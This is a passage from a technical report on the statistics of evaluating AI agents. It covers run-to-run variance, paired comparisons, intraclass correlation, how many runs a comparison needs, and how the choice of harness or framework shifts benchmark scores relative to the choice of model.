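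The between-task variance measures how much the system's chance of success differs from task to task. The within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p) across tasks, where p is the chance of success on a task. This product is 0 for a task the system always or never solves and 0.25 for one it solves half the time.

A benchmark of 100 tasks might have a between-task variance of 0.13 and a within-task variance of 0.11, which would fit a system that solves about 60% of the tasks. With one run, the variance of the average score is 0.0013 + 0.0011 = 0.0024. Its square root, the standard error, is 4.9 percentage points. Five runs reduce the standard error to 3.9 points, but no number of runs can bring it below 3.6, because extra runs don't add tasks.

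If the claim concerns only these 100 tasks, the standard error excludes the between-task term and falls from 3.3 points with one run to 1.5 with five. This standard error applies to what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, while generalized accuracy requires the larger one that includes the between-task term.

A within-task variance of 0.11 is realistic for some agents. Bjarnason and colleagues' median standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies almost exactly that. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, reports an average of 0.054 for its DeepSeek and Gemini agents and 0.125 for its GPT and Claude agents. GPT-6 Astra's results on the 50 computer tasks imply only about 0.02.

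For a fixed number of attempts, more tasks are better than more runs per task. In the example, 500 tasks attempted once each would give a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.9 for 100 tasks attempted five times each. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim et al., 2025) therefore advises using every available task before adding runs.

It is a mistake to treat five attempts at each of 100 tasks as 500 separate results, which would give a standard error of 2.2 points when the real one is 3.9. Miller warns against this. Mustahsan and colleagues print a formula that makes the same mistake, but their reported intervals are wide enough to show that they calculated them correctly. Even with the correct formula, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the usual intervals understate uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred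 tasks, because they assume a bell-shaped distribution of error.

When a model grades the runs, some of the variation in scores comes from the grader. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, measured this by having its judge score the same traces three times. The standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points for two agents. Rerunning agents built on the same two models gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. The judge may therefore account for much of the variation, though three repeats give only a rough estimate.

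Lowering the temperature to remove within-task variance may not reduce the total variance. Miller illustrates this with a true-or-false test where the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At normal temperature, the between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the within-question variance disappears but the between-question variance rises to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and extra runs can no longer reduce it.

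### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

The hypothetical team from earlier solved 62 of 100 tasks and the single agent solved 58. This four-point difference would have a standard error of 6.9 points if the systems had attempted separate sets of tasks. But they attempted the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so comparing them task by task removes much of the variation caused by task difficulty.

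Suppose both systems solved 48 of the tasks, neither solved 28, only the team solved 14 and only the single agent solved 10. The standard error of the difference is then

√(14 + 10 − (14 − 10)²/100) / 100 = 4.9 points

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +14 points. Pairing has made the estimate more precise, but the result is still compatible with the team being worse.

McNemar's test gives the same result using the 24 tasks where the systems disagree. If the two were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of these tasks, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would occur more than half the time. The test statistic is (|14 − 10| − 1)² / (14 + 10) = 0.375, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. To reach that level, the team would have had to win 18 of the 24 tasks, for a lead of 12 points.

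With a within-task variance of 0.11, two runs of one unchanged system would disagree on about 22 tasks in 100, only slightly fewer than those 24 disagreements. Most of the 4.9-point standard error therefore comes from run-to-run variation, which averaging can reduce. If the developers ran each system five times and compared the averages task by task, the standard error would fall to about 2.5 points. With ten runs, it would fall to about 2.0.

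*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that run-to-run variation is usually the main source of noise in paired comparisons in real evaluations too. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must be about 12 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing results by problem or averaging over repeated runs reduces the required gap to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

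A paired test on one run of each system assumes that chance affects each task independently, so it can still mislead if something affects the whole run, such as an overloaded server. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment by Reimers and Gurevych, who compared one score from each of two identical systems. The difference appeared significant at the 5% level in up to 26% of comparisons.

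### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA. They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation, a measure that psychologists and medical researchers use to assess how repeatable a test is:

ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

The ICC is the share of the variation in single attempts due to real differences between tasks. In the worked example it is 0.13/0.24, or 0.54. An ICC of 1 means each task gives the same result on every run, and an ICC near 0 means the choice of task hardly affects the result.

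The Spearman–Brown formula turns r, the reliability of one run, into the reliability of an average over K runs:

reliability of the average = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

With a single-run reliability of 0.5, four runs give 2/2.5, or 0.8.

An agent can have a low ICC because its success rates hardly differ from question to question, even if its results vary little between attempts. On GAIA's hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search had an ICC of 0.304 and GPT-5 had 0.629, which Mustahsan and colleagues interpret as a gain in consistency. But GPT-4o was correct on only 6.6% of attempts, so its success rates were similarly low across questions. The published figures imply a within-task variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so by that measure GPT-5 varied more from attempt to attempt. Reporting the within-task variance alongside the ICC, as Mustahsan and colleagues recommend,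 makes this difference visible.

An ICC also depends on what researchers are comparing. An ICC calculated across tasks measures how well one attempt separates easy tasks from hard ones. To choose between systems, researchers need to calculate it across configurations, as the share of variation in total scores that comes from real differences between configurations.

The ICC across configurations and the ICC across tasks can be very different. Suppose several teams attempt the same 100 tasks, their true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each run adds random error of 3.3 points. The ICC across configurations is 2² / (2² + 3.3²), or 0.27, and each team's score would have to be averaged over 11 runs to reach a reliability of 0.8. The same teams could have an ICC of 0.54 across tasks, and four runs would then be enough. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and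 colleagues (2026) concluded that comparing their configurations reliably took about five runs of each.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Researchers can estimate the number of runs they need before they start. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the smallest gain they want to detect, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number for each system as

n = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]²

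The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With σ at the study's median of 1.5 points, detecting a gain of 2 points requires 2 × (2.80 × 1.5/2)² = 8.8, which rounds up to nine runs of each system. Halving the gain to 1 point quadruples the result to 35.3, which rounds up to 36 runs of each.

For the invented team and single agent, σ is 3.3 points because there are only 100 tasks, and it would take 11 runs of each to detect a real gap of four points. This run count applies only to the benchmark's own tasks. Miller's version of the formula also accounts for the choice of tasks. With the figures from the paired example, it would take roughly 1,200 tasks with one run of each system, or 300 with five runs of each, to find out whether the team would keep its four-point lead on similar tasks.

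Some comparisons need many more runs. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay experiment, the score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above one that left on time. Runs of the same pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 spread between the six pairings' averages. With three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The researchers estimate that separating the harnesses would take between 39 and 113 runs of each, so a team choosing between them might do better to decide on cost.

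### Consistency as a property of the system

Two agents can both have a pass@1 of 50% even if one always solves the same half of the tasks and the other has an even chance on every task. People can easily work around the first agent's failures by learning which tasks not to give it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore treat consistency as a property separate from accuracy. They ran 15 models five times each on GAIA and on the 26 airline tasks of τ-bench that an earlier audit had found free of errors. Their outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

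(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. The measure is 1 when all five runs agree and 0.04 when they split three to two. An agent with an even chance on every task would average 0.2 over five runs, so 0.2 is the practical floor. An agent that fails every task scores a perfect 1.

Outcome consistency was modest for all 15 models, and recent models did not reliably improve on older ones across both benchmarks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Weak models may also score higher on this measure because they fail many tasks every time. The study used a single harness for each benchmark, so results could differ with another harness.

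The agents also varied the order of their actions from run to run, though they chose similar kinds of action. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), by contrast, found that in 1,140 traces of tool-calling tasks, agents mostly used the same tools in the same order but varied the inputs they gave those tools. Success tended to go with a more stable choice and order of tools, while variation in the inputs made little difference. That study did not cover web browsing or coding, where an agent has more freedom over the order of its steps.

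Both harnesses in Bjarnason and colleagues' study kept the agent's full history, but many others shorten it during long tasks. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that shortening the history made data-analysis agents less reliable.

Whether two runs count as having the same result depends on how the output is used. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) examined a company's document-search system and found that repeated answers were similar in meaning but worded differently. An employee looking up a policy might not notice, but an automatic comparison of the text would report a difference.

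### Repeated runs of multi-agent systems

Small differences between runs could build up as agents in a team pass work to one another, but a reviewing agent could also catch errors and make the final result more consistent. The evidence so far suggests that a team's scores can be fairly stable even though its behaviour varies a great deal.

*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran a multi-agent system three times with each of three models on a set of database tasks. The standard deviations of the pass rate ranged from 1.2 to 3.2 points, broadly similar to those of single agents.

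*When Agents Coordinate* (2026) tested teams of coding agents in two sessions, using the same team setups, prompts and model version, and compared 54 matched pairs of conditions. The sessions agreed well on some tasks but differed greatly on others. In one setup, the agents sent an average of 31.4 messages per run in one session and 2.0 in the other. These are averages over runs, so something may have changed between the sessions, and repeating runs on a single day could miss that kind of variation.

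Run-to-run variation can also make a harmless agent look harmful. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) tested a team of agents that ranks possible rare diseases for a patient, rerunning it on 624 patients with one agent left out at a time. The removed agents all run after the one that ranks the diseases, so they cannot affect the ranking. Yet the share of patients whose correct disease came first changed by up to 2.4 percentage points, because the ranking agent gave slightly different scores in every rerun. The largest change occurred when the agent that writes up the results was left out, so a reader could wrongly conclude that this agent makes the diagnoses worse. Reusing the ranking agent's saved output would have avoided the problem.

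*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) varied the number of agents making a financial decision. The reproducibility of decisions fell from 0.903 with one agent to 0.747 with ten, where 1 means perfect agreement between repeated runs. Every multi-agent configuration scored 0 on a stricter measure that also required the records of every stage to match. According to the paper, adding stages automatically makes this measure harder to satisfy. If each of five stages independently matched 90% of the time, all five would match only 59% of the time, even if no stage had become less consistent.

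### Errors that repetition leaves in place

More runs reduce the effect of chance but not of bias, which can look like consistency. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped any attempt that reached 120 seconds and counted it as wrong. An agent that needed three minutes to solve a question would therefore fail it in all 64 runs, which would raise its ICC. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set of τ-bench airline tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. Accuracy was much higher on the sound tasks, but consistency did not reliably improve, since an agent can fail a broken task as consistently as it solves a sound one.

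## Experiments that vary the harness and hold the model fixed

Once a developer knows how much a score varies across repeated runs of the same setup, they can change the harness and see whether the score moves by more than that. Few published results allow such a comparison. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, searched earlier work on nine agent benchmarks for scores of the nine models they planned to test. They found only two benchmarks on which four or more of those models had been run in the same harness.

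Harnesses also differ in many ways at once. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents along 12 dimensions, and concludes that the agents combine the same basic loops in different ways and don't fall into distinct types. Researchers therefore have no natural list of harnesses to sample from, and their results depend on which harnesses they pick.

### Three experimental designs

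When all models share a locked harness, any difference in scores beyond chance comes from the models. Zhang and colleagues note that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro with the benchmark's standard harness. A different harness could widen the gaps or change the ranking.

Researchers can instead run each model in its maker's own harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. This shows customers which product solves more tasks, but not whether the model or the harness is responsible, because both differ between products. For Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues list a score of 58.6% in SWE-agent, an open-source harness, and 72% to 75% in the harness of Grok's maker, xAI. Anyone who compared xAI's figure with a rival's SWE-agent score could mistake a gain of 13 points or more from the harness for a better model.

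A factorial design shows whether the better model depends on the harness. The smallest version runs each of two models in each of two harnesses, with the same tasks, limits and grader. The number of runs rises quickly in larger designs. Three models in three harnesses, with five runs of each combination, require 45 runs of the benchmark.

### Splitting the variance

With a full grid of scores, researchers can split the variation into three parts:

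variance of scores = variance between models + variance between harnesses + interaction

The variance between models is the variance of the models' average scores across all harnesses. The variance between harnesses is the variance of the harnesses' average scores across all models. The interaction is the variation that these averages do not explain. If it is zero, changing the harness shifts every model's score by the same amount, so the models keep their order. Chance differences between runs add to all three parts.

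For example, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 in a minimal harness and in a fuller one. With the fuller harness, GPT-5.4 gained 8.5 points, from 55.0% to 63.5%, and GLM-5.1 gained 13.0, from 52.5% to 65.5%. The 4.5-point difference between these gains measures the interaction between model and harness. It turns GPT-5.4's 2.5-point lead in the minimal harness into a 2.0-point deficit in the fuller one.

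An interaction takes more runs to detect than a simple difference, because its estimate combines the random error of four scores instead of two. With 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 3.3 points between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a 4.5-point interaction requires

4 × (2.80 × 3.3/4.5)² = 16.9

or 17 runs of each combination. Zhang and colleagues ran each combination twice.

### The 7.8-to-1 ratio

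Zhang and colleagues obtained those scores by testing three models, each with three harnesses, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their minimal harness keeps the whole history, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool. The improved harness summarises older steps, retrieves the most relevant ones, offers fewer tools and retries after some failures. The full harness adds a self-check at every step, detects repeated loops and can return to an earlier state.

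| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance averages 18.48 squared points within a row, where only the harness changes, and 2.37 within a column, where only the model changes. Zhang and colleagues present the ratio of these, 7.8, as support for their view that the harness often matters more than the model.

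Both averages include the interaction between harness and model. The table's total variance splits into 16.67 from harnesses (88%), 0.56 from models (3%) and 1.81 from the interaction (9%). About three quarters of the 2.37 average therefore comes from the interaction rather than from a consistent difference between models.

The harness effect is convincing. Every model gained at least 8.5 points between the minimal and full harnesses. The average gain was 10 points, more than five times its standard error if runs vary by the usual 3.3 points. Higher token use doesn't explain the gain, since the full harness used fewer tokens across the three models (82 million) than the minimal one (109 million). In the traces, agents in the minimal harness often found a plausible repair but then ran out of steps or broke something else. The full harness caught failed edits and useless test commands before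 the agent submitted its work. However, the harnesses differ in more than a dozen settings, so the grid cannot show which changes helped.

The ratio is much less informative, because it depends on which models and harnesses are in the grid. Zhang and colleagues picked three models whose scores on a coding leaderboard lay within 0.8 points of each other, and they designed the harnesses to be different. Replacing Kimi K2.6 with a hypothetical model that scored 10 points lower in every harness would reduce the ratio from 7.8 to 0.6. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of comparable ability and say that 7.8 is not a universal figure. But choosing comparable models makes a small model variance likely before anyone runs the experiment. They also acknowledge that the harness variance depends on which harnesses researchers sample, and that there is no standard measure of how much two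 harnesses differ.

Chance could also produce all of the reported model variance. With a standard deviation of 3.3 points between runs, an average of two runs has a variance of about 5.5 squared points. If the three models were equally good, the expected variance of their averages would be 3.7 by the formula that Zhang and colleagues use, which is more than the 2.37 in their grid. On this estimate of the noise, the true model variance could be zero, and the ratio would then have no meaningful value.

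The changes in ranking are also weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, and the order reversed in six of the nine comparisons, the most possible in a grid of this size. But if each harness ranked the models at random, there would be 4.5 reversals on average, and six would occur 47% of the time. Two of the six reversals also depend on Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved harness, a difference of one task in one of the two runs.

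However, the two runs of each combination never differed by more than one task, which suggests a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points. If that is right, chance explains little of the model variance on these 100 tasks. But such close agreement is surprising. With the usual standard deviation of 3.3 points, all nine pairs of runs would agree this closely about once in 250,000 experiments. Even with agents as consistent as GPT-6 Astra was on the computer tasks described earlier, agreement this close would occur less than 1% of the time. More independent runs would show whether these agents are so consistent, though a different set of tasks could still change the models' order.

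### Frameworks for multi-agent systems

Zhang and colleagues tested single agents. Emde and colleagues ran a factorial experiment on multi-agent benchmarks, with three frameworks (smolagents, LangGraph and LlamaIndex) and three mid-priced models (Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5). They used two domains from each of three benchmarks: MACS and MultiAgentBench, both mentioned earlier, and ConVerse, which measures how often an agent resists attacks from another agent during a conversation.

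The experiment used the same agent arrangement, tools, simulated users and limits across frameworks. Each framework kept its default settings, so the results measure what a developer gets without adjusting them.

The effect of the model was measured as the gap between the best and worst model in each framework, averaged over the three frameworks. The effect of the framework was measured the same way, using the gap between the best and worst framework for each model, averaged over the models.

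| Benchmark and domain | Average range across models | Average range across frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| MACS, travel | 23.6 | 17.7 |
| MACS, mortgages | 13.7 | 8.7 |
| ConVerse, travel planning | 16.8 | 20.1 |
| ConVerse, real estate | 17.6 | 16.0 |
| MultiAgentBench, research | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| MultiAgentBench, bargaining | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Average | 14.2 | 12.4 |

The model mattered slightly more than the framework on average and in four of the six domains. This is far from 7.8 to 1, even though these models were also similar to each other. One likely reason is that all three frameworks are working products, whereas Zhang and colleagues included a deliberately basic harness.

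Part of each range is noise. The MACS travel domain has only 30 scenarios. With a within-task variance of 0.11, the score from one run would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the highest and lowest scores of three identical systems would differ by about 10 points on average. Emde and colleagues gave partial credit, which probably makes the noise smaller than this. They advise readers to look at the overall pattern rather than at individual pairs of scores.

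The interaction between model and framework was large in the travel domain. Models account for 42% of the variance in the domain's nine scores, frameworks for 13%, and interaction and chance together for 45%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best model in smolagents, with 90.4%, and the worst in LlamaIndex, with 59.5%. This 31-point gap is hard to attribute to chance, even though it is the largest of many gaps.

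The traces show a failure that occurred only when GPT-5-mini ran in the smolagents framework. The framework requires a tool call at every step, which led GPT-5-mini to keep asking the simulated customer for clarification. MACS allows five such questions. When GPT-5-mini reached the limit, it misread the error message and repeated the same call up to 23 times, often using at least ten times as many tokens as the other models. This didn't always lower its scores. GPT-5-mini scored lower on travel tasks in smolagents than in any other framework, at 59.8%, but its mortgage score was highest there, at 85.8%.

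### Similar scores at different costs

Changing the harness can affect a system's cost much more than its score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Each model-harness pair attempted the same 50 command-line tasks once, with nearly identical instructions and a 15-minute limit per task.

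| Harness | Solved, Qwen | Solved, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

With the model fixed, the solve rates of any two harnesses differed by 0 to 8 points. The largest gap, between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax, has a 95% interval from 18 points in OpenCode's favour to zero. The two-point gap with Qwen has an interval from 12 points in OpenCode's favour to 8 in Goose's. With 50 tasks, the experiment could miss a harness effect as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found. The paper's breakdown of failures lists up to two fewer solved tasks per combination of harness and model than its main results, and by those counts the largest gap is 10 points.

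OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but part of this gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens. Goose reports only a total, while the figures for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK are sums of prompt, output and cached tokens. With Qwen, Goose's total is about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A model normally processes its instructions and the history again at every turn, so 750 tokens seems too few to cover everything it processed. Vats and Golev list counting differences as one possible cause, but they consider the 40-fold ratio robust.

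OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK are easier to compare because they count tokens the same way. With each model, the two harnesses solved the same share of tasks, but OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax. Vats and Golev cite an earlier result with a much larger gap, in which Claude Opus 4.5 used 65 times as many input tokens in one harness as in another, and the scores differed by 5.7 points.

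The harnesses also failed in different ways. Only OpenHands-SDK's failures included finished but incorrect solutions, six with Qwen and eight with MiniMax. A person supervising the agent needs to check for such failures, which a solve rate doesn't reveal. OpenCode more often ran out of time, partly because the other two harnesses stopped after 40 turns and OpenCode had no such limit.

The cheapest harness can vary by model even when the most successful one does not. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), where agents program the logic of video games, every model in the harness comparison had its highest solve rate with Claude Code. It was the most expensive harness for Qwen-3.8-Max but the cheapest for another model.

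### Five factors at once

Wiedmann and colleagues varied five parts of an agent's configuration: the information in its instructions, whether it reasons in writing, how firmly the prompt tells it to check its work, its time limit and its model. Each agent had to find and run a published specialist model for a scientific task, such as estimating how far a galaxy's light has shifted towards red. The design had 432 configurations for each of four tasks and five runs per configuration, for a total of 8,640 runs.

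In 42% of the configurations, the agent finished some of the five runs but not others. This share ranged from 18% to 72% depending on the task. Running each configuration only once could therefore mean comparing a finished answer with no answer, even if the two configurations were identical.

On three of the tasks, the specialist outperforms the language model alone. Wiedmann and colleagues scored finished runs on these tasks by how much of that gap the agent closed:

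share of gap closed = (agent's score − model's score alone) / (specialist's score − model's score alone)

They then measured each factor's effect as the difference between its best and worst levels, divided by the standard deviation across runs of the same configuration. The table gives the lowest and highest effects across the three tasks, first for three open-weight Qwen3.5 models and then for Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers tested separately.

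| Factor | Qwen3.5 models | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the task | 1.45 to 1.93 | 0.52 to 1.68 |
| Choice of model | 0.17 to 1.25 | Not applicable |
| Written reasoning | 0.17 to 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.37 |
| Time limit | 0.14 to 0.26 | 1.59 to 1.88 |
| Instruction to check the work | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

Information had the largest effect on every task for the Qwen models and for Step-3.7-Flash, an open-weight model from another company. For Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect on every task, although its effect was close to that of information on RNA structure prediction (1.80 against 1.68). A developer who tuned a system on a Qwen model and then switched to Sonnet 5 could therefore put effort into information when the time limit matters more.

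These rankings depend on the levels the researchers chose, just as the 7.8 ratio depends on the models and harnesses chosen. Agents received anything from the task description alone to a complete recipe, while the time limit ranged only from 5 to 20 minutes. With the full recipe, every finished run on the galaxy task cleared the researchers' threshold for a genuine attempt, and the average score matched the specialist's. A complete recipe does much of the agent's work, so it is not surprising that it mattered more than a larger model.

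In the galaxy task, the effect of a longer time limit also depended on what the agents knew. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. When agents had no extra information, raising the limit from 5 to 20 minutes lowered their average R² from −0.43 to −0.71. When they knew how to load the specialist, the same change raised it from −0.61 to −0.38. With the full recipe, it was 0.75 at every limit. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that extra time helps only agents that know enough to use it, while others pursue a bad approach for longer.

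A longer time limit also lets some weak runs finish when they would otherwise have produced no score, which can lower the average even if no run gets worse. The smallest Qwen model's average scores fell as the time limit increased, but the fall disappeared when the researchers compared only configurations with at least three finished runs at every time limit.

Giving an agent a checking tool can change its behavior more than instructing it to check. The strictest instruction to check the work raised the share of runs that checked answers against reference data only from 19% to 22%. Adding a tool that scored the agent's current answer roughly tripled that share. The tool compared answers with the real solution, which a deployed system would not have, so a realistic checking tool would probably help less.

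On the fourth task, a set of astronomy questions, the specialist was worse than the language model. The model alone answered 96.7% correctly, but as an agent it averaged 68.5% because it nearly always relied on the specialist. Testing only the agent would badly underestimate the model's own accuracy on these questions.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000. On some benchmarks, they compared a harness built for the benchmark's kind of task with a generalist harness that works across benchmarks. The specialised harness did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research. The generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

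Some of the gaps between harnesses were very large. Zhang and colleagues report leaderboard results on the small SWE-bench set, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led by 22 points in both harnesses, but GPT-5 in SWE-agent scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the generalist harness.

The harness's effect also depended on the model. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. Running the benchmark cost $171 with GPT-5 in SeeAct and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, with accuracies only two points apart. Kapoor and colleagues cite this ninefold difference in cost as an example of the harness's influence, but the model also changed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the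 harness.

Some low scores came from contradictions between a harness and a benchmark. AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, tells agents to return a blank answer if they cannot find the information. The harness told them to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some agents then returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader counted as a wrong answer.

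Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, reanalysed the leaderboard's data. When they predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the price of the run, adding the harness improved the prediction more than adding the model did. However, most of the leaderboard's harnesses appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a harness from that of its benchmark.

They also examined whether models keep the same ranking when the harness changes. On most benchmarks the ranking was moderately stable. On GAIA, however, a pair of models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same relative order between the two harnesses. On CORE-Bench Hard, the ranking in Claude Code tended to be the reverse of the ranking in CORE-Agent, the harness built for that benchmark, but this result covers at most the four models that had scores in Claude Code.

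### Product harnesses on CORE-Bench and in METR's tests

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard also changed sharply with the harness. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 33.33% in the generalist harness and 42.22% in CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then built a harness that used Claude Code, and the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists 77.78% for the same model. Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the team checked the result over three days. The team also corrected some grading errors by hand and declared the benchmark solved about a week after publishing the lower scores.

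The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 42.22% in Claude Code, the same as Opus 4.5 scored in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5's high score in Claude Code therefore seems to need both the newer model and the newer harness. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may train its models inside Claude Code and adapt the models and the harness to each other, though they cannot confirm this from their data.

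Product harnesses had no such advantage in other tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes about half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compares the two products with METR's default harnesses, including a very simple one in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Opus 4.5 did not have a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with the default harnesses, nor did GPT-5 with Codex.

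Opus 4.5 thus gained more than 35 points from Claude Code on CORE-Bench but showed no measurable gain in METR's tests. The two comparisons used different tasks, different graders and different harnesses as the alternative to Claude Code, so either result could be typical. It would be a mistake to assume that a product harness always gets more out of a model than a simple one does.

### The case for a locked harness

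Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) recommends comparing models on a standard harness and suggests mini-SWE-agent, which is deliberately small. It reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. If evaluators adapt the harness to each model, they may also tune it to the benchmark, and the model that receives the most attention gains an unfair advantage. A small shared harness avoids much of this problem, and other researchers can run it cheaply.

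Critics reply that no harness is neutral. A rule that requires a tool call at every step applies equally to all models but can hurt one far more than the others, as happened with GPT-5-mini. Zhang and colleagues argue that any ranking from a locked harness should come with a description of that harness. Repeating the comparison in a clearly different harness partly addresses the problem. If the ranking holds in both, readers have more reason to attribute it to the models.

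A locked harness can also understate what a model can do, which matters when people use the score to judge how capable AI has become. CORE-Bench Hard looked far from solved until someone tried another harness. To measure capability, Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code, while Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several harnesses and taking the best result.

Reporting the best of several harness scores tends to overstate performance. If three harnesses are equally good and each gets one run on 100 tasks, the highest score will be about 2.8 points too high on average, by chance. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

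### The case for testing the system as deployed

Customers use a model and a harness together, so a firm choosing a coding agent needs the score of the whole system it will run. Gundlach and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to use the harness people will use in practice. This applies even more to multi-agent systems, where the prompts, roles and message routes are much of what the developer builds, so a test that removed them to isolate the model would no longer test the whole system.

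Zhang and colleagues agree that harness improvements are real gains for users, but they object when people read a product's score as a ranking of models. A firm that sees a product score of 75% and uses the same model in its own software may get a very different result. The score also applies only to the version tested, and the product's maker can change the harness at any time.

Some people expect the issue to fade as models learn to manage their own tools and history. Zhang and colleagues respond that harnesses have so far grown more elaborate as models improved, and that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code for newer models instead of removing them. This evidence is inconclusive because a company may keep adding features after they stop helping. METR's result suggests that simple harnesses can perform about as well as elaborate ones on at least some tasks.

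The invented team's lead over the single agent, 62 tasks to 58, may come from a better harness, since harness changes alone raised every model's score by at least 8.5 points in Zhang and colleagues' grid. To check, the developers could build both systems in a plain harness, then build both again with the same retries and output checks added. If the team leads by about four points in both harnesses, better error handling is an unlikely explanation. If the lead disappears when the single agent also has retries and checks, the developers should credit those features instead of teamwork.

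With this design, six runs of each of the four configurations, or 24 in total, give an 80% chance of detecting an average lead of four points. Comparing the team with the single agent directly in one harness would take almost as many runs, 22 in total. Detecting a four-point change in the lead from one harness to the other would take 22 runs of each configuration, or 88 in total. Neither experiment would rule out the extra computation that three agents use as an explanation for the lead.

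## Comparing many agents with one at equal cost

A planner, a coder and a reviewer together call the model more often than a single agent does, and extra calls can raise a score even if the agents never cooperate. A single agent can also use extra computation, either by answering a question several times and keeping the most common answer or by reasoning for longer. To find out whether cooperation itself helps, researchers need an equal-cost comparison, in which the team and the single agent get the same amount of a stated resource, such as tokens or money.

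### Splitting a gain into computation and coordination

Let S be a single agent's score in one plain attempt, M the team's score, and B the best score that a single agent could reach with the team's budget. The team's gain over the plain attempt then has two parts:

M − S = (B − S) + (M − B)

B − S is the gain from computation and M − B is the gain from coordination. Nobody knows B exactly, but the score of any single-agent method that costs no more than the team is a lower bound on it.

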